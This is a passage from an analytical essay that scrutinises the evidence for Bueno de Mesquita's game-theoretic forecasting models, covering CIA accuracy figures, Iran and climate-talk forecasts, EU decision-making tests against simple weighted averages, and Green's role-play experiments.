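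The other dispute concerns errors in the experts' estimates. Brandt and colleagues complained that Bueno de Mesquita's models ignore experts' uncertainty about capability, salience and resolve. He replied that he had been dealing with it for more than ten years. He runs the model many times with randomly varied inputs and reports a range that contains 95% of the results. To predict when a deal will come, he asks the experts how much time usually passes between bargaining rounds.

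This handles the problem with Greece well. If Greece's salience could be anything from 50 to 90 with equal probability, about a third of the runs would put the weighted median at 10 years and the rest at 7. An adviser who saw that pattern would know not to rely on a single figure. But varying the inputs does not test the rules, and a program with the wrong *Q* would be wrong in every run. It also doesn't help much when the experts all make the same mistake. If they all believe that an adversary cares little about an issue when it is in fact ready to fight, runs that vary around their estimate will mostly repeat the error.

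## Forecasts made before the event: the CIA's record, Iran and the Paris climate talks

The CIA's accuracy figure of about 90% for Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model comes from Stanley Feder, who spent 20 years as a political analyst and intelligence officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. Feder described the agency's experience with the model in an article for its internal journal. A 1995 book reprinted the article after the CIA declassified it, and Feder returned to the subject in 2002.

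### What the CIA counted

According to Feder, the CIA ran the model on "scores of issues" before anyone knew the outcomes and compared the results with its own analysts' work. His account appears in a 2007 magazine profile of Bueno de Mesquita, republished by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita was a senior fellow. Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700 and attributes that figure to Feder's evaluations. The figure may cover more years of use, in which case it is unclear whether anyone scored all the forecasts in the same way.

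Writers often cite a second source for the 90% figure, Ray and Russett's *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (1996). The two political scientists wrote it to answer critics who thought the unexpected end of the Cold War had discredited their field, and they offered Bueno de Mesquita's model as evidence that political forecasting can work. Their notes cite Feder's article for the CIA's experience. Ray and Russett also say that most of the forecasts came from Decision Insights, a company Bueno de Mesquita had founded with two colleagues in 1981. They gathered further examples but did not repeat the CIA's test, so their article adds little independent support for the figure.

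The headline number also doesn't show how well the analysts did. In Feder's archery metaphor, a forecast could hit the target or, if it was exactly right, the bull's-eye. The model hit the target about 90% of the time, and so did the government analysts who had supplied its inputs. The model hit the bull's-eye about 60% of the time, about twice as often as the analysts.

Kesten Green, a researcher who compares forecasting methods, pointed out in 2002 that the model and the analysts had the same 90% hit rate. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied that Green had left out the bull's-eye figures from the same study. Both are right about what Feder reported. Whether the model's extra precision matters depends on the decision. The CIA asked, for example, what the Philippines would do about the US military bases there. An official who only needed to know whether the bases would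 stay open could have relied on the analysts, but one negotiating the terms would have had more use for the model.

Feder also found that whenever the model and the analysts disagreed, the model proved right. Since their hit rates were equal, the disagreements were probably mostly about detail. If they had often disagreed about the general direction, the model's hit rate would have been well above the analysts'. Feder told the magazine that even when the analysts' reports were right, they were vague compared with the model's forecasts. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from having to produce a number. Analysts who had to name a point on the same scale might also have hit the bull's-eye more often.

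It is also unclear how close a forecast had to be to count as a bull's-eye, or even as on target. The same problem affects another figure in the profile, from a study of 21 European Community decisions that put the probability that the predicted outcome occurred at 97%. This can't be a simple hit rate, because 20 correct forecasts out of 21 would be 95% and all 21 would be 100%.

### Easy questions and simple averages

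In 2009 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, reviewed three books on forecasting, including one by Bueno de Mesquita. He called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive and noted that few social scientists track their own accuracy. But he thought the 90% figure meant little unless readers knew how hard the questions were. Meteorologists can do that well, he wrote, by predicting that it will not rain in Phoenix. Someone who always predicts war will foresee every war but also raise many false alarms.

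Bueno de Mesquita answered with a list, drawn from Feder and from Ray and Russett, of 18 questions the model had addressed. They include whether the Italian government would fall over the indexing of wages, who would win Nicaragua's 1990 election, and whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These outcomes were harder to predict than the weather in Phoenix. In Nicaragua, for instance, many polls had the governing Sandinistas ahead, but they lost.

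The list does not include the forecasts or the outcomes, however. Some of the questions, such as what Japan's foreign trade policy would look like, would be hard to score. The CIA has declassified that it asked these questions, but not the years in which it asked them. Without the dates, an outsider can't work out how accurate a forecast of no change would have been.

Feder's account also leaves out false alarms. He explained that analysts could use the model to spot governments in danger. If the predicted outcome on a major issue was far from what a prime minister wanted, that prime minister was vulnerable to a defeat in parliament. Feder said the CIA foresaw the fall of several governments this way over 20 years. Judging the method also requires knowing how many of the governments it marked as vulnerable survived.

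Tetlock also objected that individual experts are easy to beat. An average of several people's forecasts usually does so, because their errors partly cancel out. The model also combines information from several experts, so its advantage over any one of them might come entirely from the pooling, not the game theory. Feder's comparison doesn't settle this, because the published accounts don't include results for a simple weighted mean of the same inputs.

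Bueno de Mesquita agreed that this was the important challenge. Part of his answer relies on tests with European Union data, which compare his models directly with weighted averages. He also ran a new test, in which he gave the Predictioneer's Game 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it predict their scores on Polity, a widely used index of democracy and autocracy, for every year to 2008. The baseline forecast was that each country would keep its 1980 score.

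On a scale of 0 to 100, the model's mean error in the 1980s was 16 points, twice the baseline's 8. The model did better than the baseline in the 1990s, with an error of 20 points against 26, and from 2001 to 2008, with 19 against 29. Bueno de Mesquita also checked the model's predictions of which countries would change their type of government over the whole period. The model was wrong about eight of 98 countries, predicting six changes that didn't happen and missing two that did. A rule that predicted change everywhere would have been wrong about 26.

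Bueno de Mesquita had shown that the model could beat a forecast of no change over the long run. Although the test used only data from 1980, it was retrospective. He knew when he designed it that communism had collapsed in Europe, and he estimated each government's resolve from a theory that he and a colleague published in 2009. The theory implied that the most democratic governments would not change, so he entered them as completely inflexible. This helped the model correctly predict stability.

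The test is also open to Tetlock's point about averaging. Bueno de Mesquita measured each country's influence by the size of its economy, which gave rich democracies most of the weight. Japan's influence multiplied by its salience, for example, was about two and a half times the Soviet Union's. A simple rule that moved every country part of the way toward the weighted mean would also have predicted a more democratic world. He did not report how such a rule would have scored.

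### Khomeini's succession

In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita published an article in *PS*, a journal of the American Political Science Association, about who would lead Iran after its supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. According to the Hoover Institution profile, his model predicted that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead the country together. He recalls that Iran specialists at the association's next meeting called him an idiot. Khomeini died in June 1989. Khamenei became supreme leader the next day, and Iranians elected Rafsanjani president within two months. The profile says his loudest critic later apologized in public.

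This may be the most impressive single forecast in the public record, because it was specific, published five years ahead, and contrary to what the experts believed. The profile exaggerates how surprising it was by describing Rafsanjani as an obscure junior cleric. In 1984 he was the speaker of Iran's parliament, and Khamenei was the country's president.

The forecast also benefited from the timing of Khomeini's death. The expected heir was another cleric, Hossein-Ali Montazeri, whom a clerical assembly formally designated in 1985. Khomeini dismissed him only in March 1989, after Montazeri had criticized mass executions of prisoners. If Khomeini had died a year earlier, Montazeri would probably have succeeded him, and the same forecast would have been wrong. We can't tell from one success whether the model correctly estimated that Montazeri's support was weak or was right for reasons that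 had little to do with the quarrel that ended his chances.

### Iran's nuclear program

In another well-known forecast about Iran, made in a TED talk and in interviews in 2009, Bueno de Mesquita predicted that the country would come close to being able to build a nuclear weapon but would not build one. The *New York Times Magazine* reported that he expected Iran to be on the brink by early 2010 and then go no further. He cites the TED talk as evidence that his models can predict when something will happen.

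The main part of the forecast held up for many years. Iran had not built a bomb by June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. The timing looks less accurate. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in February 2010, still far from the roughly 90% that weapons usually require, and began enriching to 60% in 2021. A defender of the forecast could say that a country can be on the brink in other ways, since nobody had defined "brink" in advance.

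Even the part of the forecast that held up is weak evidence for the model. Iran had no bomb in 2009, so anyone who predicted no change would have been right too. US intelligence agencies had also concluded in 2007 that Iran stopped working on a weapon's design in 2003. And we can't tell from the absence of a bomb whether Iran's leaders wanted only the ability to build one, or wanted a bomb but held back because of sanctions, sabotage and the risk of attack. The forecast would be correct in either case, but an American president deciding whether to bomb or negotiate would need to know which was true.

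The book that Tetlock reviewed also contained forecasts about relations between Iran and Iraq and about politics in both countries and in Pakistan. Many depended on how many troops President Obama would commit to the region. Conditional forecasts can help a government choose between policies, but outsiders can score them only for the policy it chooses. Bueno de Mesquita judged his predictions for Pakistan quite accurate, and says he reviewed them in an epilogue to the paperback edition. He wrote that epilogue in February 2010, although the predictions covered 2010 and 2011.

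### Which forecasts become public

Most people hear about forecasts like these through lists of successes. At a 2009 event, recorded in the Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*, the speaker who introduced Bueno de Mesquita credited him with predicting Brezhnev's successor, the implementation of Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Persian Gulf War. The speaker listed no misses, and then mentioned the 90% accuracy rate.

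According to the Hoover profile, Bueno de Mesquita has made more than 2,000 predictions. Someone who made 2,000 predictions and was right only half the time would still have 1,000 successes to choose from. Bueno de Mesquita's record may be far better than that, but the lists of his successes don't show how often he was wrong.

Much of the record is secret. In 2007 Bueno de Mesquita's consulting firm charged at least $50,000 for a project on two issues, and it kept its current clients confidential. Ray and Russett, citing a telephone call with the chairman of Decision Insights, report that the firm had served more than 37 private clients in the preceding 18 months. Companies and governments have good reasons for secrecy, since an adversary that read the forecast could change its plans, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from verifying the hit rate.

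Some of the public successes are also less striking than they sound. Before the 2004 US election, the Pentagon asked Bueno de Mesquita whether al-Qaeda would attack the United States, as it had attacked Madrid that March. He said that it would not, and that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, would resurface around Thanksgiving. Zawahiri released a video that November. But there had been no large al-Qaeda attack in the United States since 2001, and Zawahiri had already released several messages in 2004. The timing of the video is some evidence of the forecast's accuracy, but it would be stronger evidence if we knew how wide a range of dates would have counted as a success.

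The evidence that a forecast was made before the event is also sometimes weak. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, says that some strategic analysts foresaw that economic decline was bringing the Soviet Union to a breaking point. For this he cites a newspaper report from April 1995, more than three years after the Soviet Union broke up. An assessment of the 1991 Soviet coup is better documented. According to Ray and Russett, Decision Insights dated the assessment August 19, the day the coup began and two days before it collapsed.

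Bueno de Mesquita has a reasonable answer to the charge that his record is hidden. He says that he and others have published hundreds of forecasts in peer-reviewed journals and books, most of them accepted before the outcomes were known. Anyone can look up these forecasts, which cover subjects such as Taiwan's nuclear plans, the 1992 French referendum on European integration and disputes in the South China Sea. Ray and Russett mention a forecast on Korea that was printed after the United Nations vote it predicted, but they cite an editor's note that the journal had accepted it earlier.

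Publishing forecasts before the event keeps hindsight from influencing them, but it doesn't show how often they were right. Measuring that would require collecting all the forecasts, deciding which outcomes each one ruled out, and counting the misses. Bueno de Mesquita's reply to Tetlock cites many of the publications but doesn't give such a count. The forecasters also chose which problems to write about, and may have preferred those on which they felt confident.

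### Copenhagen, 2009

Two of the researchers who made forecasts for the Paris climate talks had earlier made them for the Copenhagen summit of December 2009. Governments had hoped to agree there on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required only industrialized countries to cut their emissions. The summit ended without a binding treaty.

Bueno de Mesquita had predicted in *Foreign Policy* magazine that October that Copenhagen would be a bust because, he argued, governments rarely sacrifice their own interests for the common good. He had made the same forecast in his book, and he says it went against mainstream opinion when he wrote it. Frans Stokman made a more detailed prediction using his model of trades between issues. According to Sprinz and colleagues, the model identified two issues that would block a comprehensive agreement: whether the new treaty should extend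 the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make emission cuts that outsiders could verify.

The journalist Pashley, in *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*, adds that Stokman expected a weak, voluntary agreement with slightly deeper pledges than those made under Kyoto and a limited fund for adapting to climate change. This is a better forecast than a prediction of failure alone, because it could have been wrong in more ways. Still, neither man's success is much evidence for his equations. A model built on coercion and a model built on trades both predicted that this negotiation would fail, and a skeptic with no model could have reached the same conclusion from the long dispute over who should cut emissions.

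### Paris, 2015

The forecasts for the Paris climate talks are a better test. Sprinz and colleagues, who included Stokman and Bueno de Mesquita, picked the questions beforehand, published their predictions in October and November 2015, and reported the errors on every issue after the talks ended with an agreement on December 12. They compared three methods on 13 issues, each scaled from 0 to 100. On climate finance, for example, 0 meant keeping the existing target of $100 billion a year, 40 meant $200 billion and 100 meant $500 billion or more.

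The first method was a survey. In September 2015 the researchers asked 104 experts where on each scale the talks would end, and 38 replied. About a third were researchers and a quarter were negotiators, and most came from Western countries. The second method was Stokman's exchange model, in two versions. One let governments trade concessions across all 13 issues, and the other only within groups of related issues, such as those about money. The third was the Predictioneer's Game, which treated each issue separately.

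The table gives the mean absolute errors. The row for a constant forecast of 50 comes from applying that rule to the published outcomes and is not from the study.

| Forecast | Mean error, all 13 issues | Mean error without the 2050 and 2100 goals | Issues within 10 points | Issues off by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' forecasts | 14.9 | 11.6 | 6 | 1 |
| Exchange model, trades within groups | 18.6 | 17.1 | 2 | 1 |
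| 50 on every issue | 18.8 | 15.9 | 4 | 1 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 18.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Individual experts | 20.8 | 21.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange model, trades across all issues | 24.4 | 22.5 | 0 | 3 |

The constant forecast, which needed no data on any government, did about as well as the better models across all 13 issues and beat them on the 11 that didn't concern long-term emission goals. This suggests that the estimates of position, capability, salience and resolve added little accuracy in this case. It doesn't make the models worthless, since a midpoint is a sensible guess when the scale runs from the least to the most ambitious outcome under discussion. Sprinz and colleagues did not report the error of the weighted mean, which would have been the natural baseline.

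The experts' average had the lowest error, and it was closer to the outcome than the Predictioneer's Game on nine of the 13 issues. This is weak evidence that experts predict better than the model, because if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 27% of the time. The experts' advantage over the better version of the exchange model was even less certain. The issues were also connected, so they provide less evidence than 13 separate negotiations would.

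Sprinz and colleagues' main finding is that the pooled forecast beat the individual ones on all 13 issues, a difference they call highly significant. But the pooled forecast could not have done worse, because they measured the individual experts by their average error, and the error of an average can never be larger than the average of the errors. Suppose the outcome is 50 and two experts predict 30 and 80. Their errors are 20 and 30, for an average of 25, but their average forecast of 55 is off by only 5. If they predict 60 and 80, both are too high, so their errors don't cancel out and both measures are 20.

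Averaging the experts' forecasts cut the error from 20.8 to 14.9, or by more than a quarter, so many of the experts must have been wrong in opposite directions. An adviser who can't tell in advance which expert is best would do well to average their forecasts. The study doesn't give the number of experts, out of 38, who did better than the average forecast.

The experts and the models also made their larger errors on different issues. On climate finance, the agreement called for an unspecified increase above $100 billion, which the researchers coded as 20. The experts had predicted 17 on average, while the models predicted between 41 and 60, or about $200 billion to $300 billion a year. Perhaps the experts knew that rich countries would avoid naming a figure, whatever the developing countries demanded. On emissions in 2100, governments agreed to aim for net zero, coded as 80. The experts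 had expected a vague goal and predicted 33, while the three model forecasts were between 85 and 91.

Not all of those numbers were true advance forecasts. Before the talks, Bueno de Mesquita and Detlef Sprinz published predictions that left out the 2050 and 2100 goals because they considered the data incomplete. They added both goals when they scored the model afterward. They also changed the exchange model's estimates of each government's capability so that both models used the same ones. They say that the scored predictions differ only marginally from the published ones and that the main findings don't depend on the changes. Scoring the original predictions as well would have been cleaner.

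A bigger problem was deciding what governments had agreed to. The researchers first asked 12 outside experts to place the outcomes on the scales. Only six did, and their answers were more than 20 points apart on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers then coded the text themselves, twice, with nearly identical results, and listed the article or decision behind each score. By then they knew what their own models had predicted. Nothing suggests that they favored a model, and the survey did best on their coding. But a gap of one or two points between models means very little when informed readers of the same agreement disagree by more than 20.

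Negotiators shared the scholars' confusion. A member of one large delegation told the researchers that negotiators spent much of their next conference, in Bonn in May 2016, working out what they had decided in Paris. Vague wording can help governments reach a deal, because each can tell its public that it won. It also means a model could correctly predict that governments would sign, and roughly where they would compromise, while the governments still disagreed about what they had promised.

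## Tests on past European Union decisions

The Paris comparison covered 13 connected issues in one negotiation, too few to rank models with much confidence. The European Union offers far more cases. Golub (2020) points out in *Power in the European Union* that the EU has no army of its own and a tiny budget, but adopts hundreds of laws a year. Governments that want different things have to agree on these laws, the final texts are public, and researchers can interview the officials who took part.

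A shared set of cases also makes a bad result harder to explain away. According to Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, earlier critics could always blame a favorite model's failures on the choice of cases.

### The 162 issues

A team that included Robert Thomson and Frans Stokman, the inventor of the exchange model, collected data on 66 legislative proposals that the EU's 15 governments discussed in 1999 and 2000. The team published its results in a 2006 book, *The European Union Decides*. The proposals covered everyday matters such as health warnings on tobacco and money for student exchanges. The team included only proposals that had appeared in Agence Europe, a daily EU news service, and that an expert confirmed were at least somewhat controversial. Arregui, who used the data to compare three models, notes that the proposals are not a random sample of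 EU laws.

Doctoral students interviewed more than 150 experts, most of them officials, for an average of 100 minutes each. The experts divided the proposals into 162 controversial issues. On each issue, they placed the 15 governments, the European Commission (the EU's executive, which drafts laws) and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100. The ends of the scale were the most extreme positions any of them held. The experts also estimated salience and placed the final decision on the scale.

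Only 20 of the issues had a natural unit, such as an amount of money. On 109 others, the experts ranked the options and judged the distances between them, and the remaining 33 had only two positions. If a model predicts the wrong position on a two-position issue, it can be off by 100 points. A few errors of that size raise the mean error a great deal but barely affect the median, so the ranking of the models sometimes depends on which measure is used.

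Capability was the hardest input to estimate. Golub reports how 18 informants rated the power of the EU's institutions on a scale from 0 to 100. Under one procedure, the Council of Ministers, where the governments vote, may ignore the Parliament's opinion. Ratings for that procedure ranged from 0 to 75 for the Parliament and from 10 to 100 for the Commission. Most of the tests therefore used scores calculated from the voting rules.

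### Averages against bargaining models

Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, compared the models' forecasts in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, a chapter of the 2006 book. He found that the weighted mean did about as well as any of the more complex models, or better.

The weighted mean did not do very well either. Golub notes that it typically missed by 17 to 27 points, depending on the procedure and voting rule, and that a plain average of the positions, which ignores capability and salience, was just as accurate. The weighted mean therefore failed the test Achen had proposed, that a model should have to beat a very simple baseline.

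Schneider and colleagues report that the expected utility model did much worse than the weighted mean and the exchange model, and only slightly better than "procedural" models, which predict the outcome from the formal rules on who may propose, amend and veto. The expected utility model had done as well as its rivals, or a little better, in the smaller 1994 study that included the car-emissions example, but they attribute that result to luck.

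They also suggest a reason threats explained so little. EU governments negotiate constantly, and their allies change from one issue to the next. A majority that could outvote a minority usually accommodates it, because the majority's members will need the minority's help on something else later. In December 2004, Cyprus was resisting an agreement to open talks with Turkey. According to Dutch diplomats, the French president, Jacques Chirac, overcame its opposition by telling its president that this was "not the way we do business in the EU."

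In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita ran both of his models on the same data. The table gives the mean absolute errors when every party has equal capability, so that the weights depend only on salience. The 37 and 111 issues are overlapping subsets of the 162. The nine issues are separate, and they are the only ones for which experts had estimated resolve. On all the others, he set every party's resolve score to 50.

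| Forecast | All 162 issues | 111 new issues | 37 issues with no fallback policy | 9 issues with resolve data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility model | 30.2 | 31.1 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| Weighted median | 28.2 | 27.9 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 22.8 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| Weighted mean | 22.5 | 23.8 | 19.4 | 11.8 |

Across all 162 issues, the Predictioneer's Game was about as accurate as the weighted mean, with a slightly lower median error (12.7 against 14.4). The older expected utility model's rounds of challenges and concessions made its forecasts less accurate than the weighted median, which takes a few seconds to calculate.

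### Are competitive issues a fairer test?

Bueno de Mesquita argues that most EU decisions are the wrong test for his models. He designed them for disputes in which the parties might coerce each other, and he expects them to do poorly where the same parties trade favors year after year. He made this argument in 2011, but he had already asked whether the issues belonged to a repeated game when he reviewed the project's early results in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004).

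To find more competitive issues, he picked out the 37 on which the EU had no existing policy to fall back on if talks failed. He reasoned that governments had already dealt with the other 125 and had probably settled into trading favors over them. As he had predicted, the Predictioneer's Game did better on the 37 issues, with a mean error of 16.9 against 19.4 for the weighted mean. The table implies that the weighted mean did better on the other 125 by about one point, which also fits his prediction.

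It is reasonable to test a model on the kind of bargaining it was built to predict. But the absence of a fallback policy is an indirect sign of coercion, and the results for his older model count against using it. That expected utility model is also about coercion, so it should have done better relative to the weighted mean on the 37 more competitive issues. Instead, it trailed by 10 points on those issues, compared with about 8 on all 162.

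The newer model's lead also depends on giving every party equal capability. When Bueno de Mesquita used the original project's scores, which give large countries more weight on issues decided by majority vote, the model and the weighted mean tied at 19.7 on the 37 issues. On the 111 issues that involved new laws, which he also considered relatively competitive, the weighted mean was more accurate, at 24.7 against 28.0. He justifies equal capability by saying that EU members are so cooperative that they treat each other more or less as equals. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that these issues are a good test because they are less cooperative.

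Even if the two models were equally capable, one could have gained this lead on the 37 issues by chance. The average difference of 2.5 points per issue adds up to about 92 points, which is less than the error a model can make on a single issue by choosing the wrong end of the scale. The two forecasts were identical on 11 issues, so the whole difference comes from the other 26.

Bueno de Mesquita also used a regression to select the forecasts that best explain the outcomes. It selected the Predictioneer's Game for each competitive subset and the weighted mean for all 162 issues. But he entered only the versions that gave all parties equal capabilities, partly because those had matched the known outcomes better, so the regression does not independently test that assumption.

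The nine issues with resolve data look like the best evidence for the newer model. Its error on them was 8.9, a quarter lower than the weighted mean's and less than half the expected utility model's. Replacing the experts' resolve scores with 50 for everyone raised the error to about 22, nearly twice the weighted mean's, so the model's accuracy seems to have depended heavily on knowing who would hold out.

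However, the test covered only nine issues, and the model's total advantage over the weighted mean across them was 26 points. Hindsight may also have influenced the experts' resolve scores if they gave them after the talks. In the Paris forecasts, which used estimates of resolve made mostly before the talks ended, the model's mean error was 19.5. The result is also less encouraging for crises, because the input that helped the model most may be the one an adversary is most likely to hide. Fearon argued that governments have good reasons to misrepresent their willingness to fight.

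### Which measure of accuracy matters

In 2010, Schneider, Finke and Bailer tested four versions of the Nash bargaining solution on the 162 issues. One treated all parties alike, and another gave more weight to those with more voting power. A third took salience into account and allowed deals across issues. The fourth tested Schelling's idea that a negotiator who is constrained at home can get a better deal. For that version, the researchers scored how much power each national parliament's EU committee had and how far its politics differed from the government's.

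| Forecast | Mean error | Exactly right | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, with salience | 19.5 | 19% | 45% |
| Nash, all parties alike | 21.0 | 20% | 43% |
| Nash, with pressure from parliaments | 22.9 | 18% | 39% |
| Nash, with voting power | 25.5 | 36% | 46% |
| Median position | 27.2 | 33% | 39% |

The version with salience had the lowest mean error, but the version with voting power was exactly right almost twice as often. Because the voting-power version had a much higher mean error, it must have been far off on many other issues. A negotiator who needs the exact outcome might prefer it, while one who mainly wants to avoid large errors would do better with the salience version. None of the forecasts came within 10 points of the outcome even half the time. Including domestic pressure made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that constraints at home gave governments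 little bargaining advantage in everyday lawmaking.

Bueno de Mesquita found that the salience version had a lower mean error than either of his own models under all four combinations of procedure and voting rule. He points out that Schneider and colleagues did not publish median errors, so the Predictioneer's Game might still do better on a typical issue.

Later researchers tried to improve the inputs instead of the equations. Golub reviewed studies of which governments got outcomes close to their own positions. Governments with more votes did no better than small countries, and in some studies they did worse. Finland, for example, did better than France, Germany and Italy. Golub then used a program that mimics evolution to search for the capability scores that best reproduced the 162 outcomes. These scores may indicate something about who had influence in those years, but because he fitted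 them to known outcomes, a low error on the same issues would not show that they can predict new ones.

### Negotiations with higher stakes

Franchino and Mariotto (2022), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, studied negotiations in which failure would have done much more damage. Between 1997 and 2013, EU governments wrote and revised the rules that limit their budget deficits and debts. A breakdown in 1997 would probably have kept some countries out of the euro, and one during the later debt crisis might have helped break up the currency. Franchino and Mariotto identified 35 disputed issues and placed each government's position on a scale from 0 (no change) to 100 (the most ambitious reform).

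The weighted mean again had the lowest mean error, 18.5 points, compared with 20.3 for a plain average. A procedural model based on the assumption that failure to agree would be very damaging had an error of 20.0. The standard version of that model, based on the assumption that governments would keep the existing rule on an issue if they failed to agree, had an error of 31.4. A Nash model with the same assumption as the standard version had the largest error, 47.9.

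These two models predicted too little change. In the models, a government satisfied with the existing rule on one issue had nothing to lose if talks failed, but in reality it might have lost the euro. Franchino and Mariotto suggest that misjudging what governments would lose if talks failed may be why procedural models have done so poorly in other tests. Other researchers had found that a procedural model that included the existing rules did best on the later reforms, but they had grouped the disputes into a few broad dimensions, which may explain the difference.

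This is probably the most useful EU result for someone studying crises. In Fearon's example, an analyst who misjudged the cost of war would also misjudge what each side could accept. The EU case also shows how large the resulting errors can be when researchers have the negotiating documents.

Researchers also have to interpret the final text of a decision before they can score it. In 1997, Germany and the Netherlands wanted automatic exemptions from the deficit rules only for countries whose economies had shrunk by at least 2%. France, Italy and Belgium wanted to leave exemptions to the Council's judgment. The governments put the 2% threshold in the regulation but also let the Council excuse countries with milder recessions, so Franchino and Mariotto scored the outcome as 50. A researcher who overlooked that clause might have seen a German victory and scored it close to 100.

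### Do errors in the data favor simple averages?

Slapin (2014), in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, doubts that researchers can use the EU data to distinguish between most models. He simulated 150 issues on which one party made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so that a procedural model was correct by design. He then added random errors to the positions and outcomes and checked whether a regression could still identify the correct model. It did so in 77% of runs when the errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, but in fewer than 2% when the standard deviation was 8 points. At 8 points, the results usually favored the Nash solution instead. Slapin expects errors of at least 8 points in the real data.

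An average is less sensitive to such errors because mistakes about different parties tend to cancel out. The procedural forecast may depend on the exact position of a single party, so one mistake can make it badly wrong.

Leinaweaver and Thomson replied in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error* (2014) that Slapin's result came from an unrealistic assumption about how positions are distributed. They found that with more realistic distributions, a correct procedural model would have ranked first even with large errors in the data. Thomson had helped to collect those data, so he had a stake in the dispute, but the two sides' simulations can be compared directly. Franchino and Mariotto later found some support for Slapin's concern. When they added increasingly large random errors to their own data, the procedural model that had ranked second fell to third from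 last, while the bargaining models were less affected.

Slapin's argument could also help explain the poor results of the expected utility model, because a small change in one input can sharply change its forecasts. The model would then be a better theory than the tests suggest, but no more useful to an adviser, who will usually have worse information about a foreign government than the EU researchers had.

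### Predicting forms of government

Bueno de Mesquita's test of the Predictioneer's Game on countries' levels of democracy after 1980 is a useful comparison because it was unrelated to the EU. In the 1980s, the model's mean error was larger than that of a forecast of no change, but after that it was smaller. The median errors he also published are less favorable to the model.

| Median error | 1981–1990 | 1991–2000 | 2001–2008 |
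|---|---|---|---|
| No change since 1980 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 9 | 15 | 12 |

For a typical country, predicting no change was still more accurate than the model in the 1990s. The model had a lower mean error in that decade because it avoided some very large errors, presumably on countries where the form of government had changed completely.

In another version of the test, Bueno de Mesquita sorted countries into autocracies, democracies and those in between. The model put 73% of the yearly cases in the right group, compared with 48% for a rule that always chose the middle group. He does not give the score for predicting no change, which is a stronger baseline. The model correctly classified only half of the democratic cases, 642 of 1,282, and put nearly all the rest in the middle group. Most of the 642 probably came from 22 countries that already had a perfect democracy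 score in 1980 and that he had entered as completely unwilling to change.

### What carries over to a crisis

The EU tests were retrospective, but they were less exposed to hindsight than many. The researchers tried to interview experts before the final decision and, if necessary, went back later to ask about the outcome. But Schneider and colleagues describe this as the ideal case and don't say how often it happened. Accounts also differ on when governments held the positions that the experts described. Arregui says the experts gave each government's preference just after the Commission introduced its proposal, while Schneider and colleagues say they gave its position shortly before the Council reached its common position. Later positions would make prediction easier, because some of the bargaining would already be over.

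The cases also omit negotiations that produced no decision. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the 2006 data exclude proposals that the Commission withdrew or that governments were still discussing when the data collection ended. A model could therefore do well on all 162 issues without being able to tell a negotiation that will succeed from one that will collapse, which is often what leaders in a crisis most need to know.

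The accuracy of simple averages may not carry over to two-sided confrontations either, because errors have little chance to cancel out when there are so few parties, and each one shifts the average more. Suppose eight governments want 0, eight want 100, and all have equal weight, so the weighted mean is 50. If one of the governments that want 100 actually has twice the salience the analyst estimated, the correct mean is 53. With only one government on each side, the same mistake would make the correct mean 67.

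Bueno de Mesquita may be right that his models would do better where coercion is a real possibility, but these tests can't show whether he is, because no EU government was threatening another with force. His argument also means that a low error on EU data, such as the 8.9 on the nine issues, is weak evidence about a military crisis. He says that researchers need to test the models in more varied settings before judging where each works best. The weighted mean always falls somewhere between the parties' positions, so in a crisis it will predict a compromise even when one side has already decided to attack.

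## Experiments that asked people to predict disguised past conflicts

Kesten Green, who had questioned what the CIA's accuracy figure showed, compared ways of predicting what people in a conflict will decide. He used real disputes that could have ended in a strike or a war. Several of Green's participants had to consider whether talks would break down, whereas the EU data left out negotiations that produced no decision.

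### How the experiments worked

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports experiments in which participants read a description of a real conflict, usually with the names changed, and a list of possible decisions. In one case, the managers of a steel company disagreed about whether to invest in expensive new technology. Participants had to predict whether the company would buy no new plants, one or two. The company was British Steel, and it bought two. A forecast was correct only if it matched the actual decision, so a person guessing among the three options had a 33% chance of being correct.

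Some students read the material and chose an option, which Green calls unaided judgment. Game theorists received the same material by email. Other students acted out the dispute in simulated interactions. Each read a description of one role and then of the conflict before meeting the students playing the other roles. They improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and Green used that decision as the forecast. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, who stepped in if the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes.

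Green emailed 558 addresses, most of them from game theory societies, and 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts about six conflicts. Their forecasts were correct 37% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judgment and 64% for simulated interactions. These averages count each conflict equally. Much of the student data came from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, and his colleagues.

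In one of the six cases, the students played only one side, the board of the drug company Upjohn, which had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug that US regulators wanted off the market. This was the only case in which the game theorists did best, with 84% correct against 76% for the role-plays. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) excluded it because it did not involve interaction between adversaries. In the other five cases, the game theorists were right 28% of the time, unaided students 27% and simulated interactions 61%, compared with 28% expected by chance.

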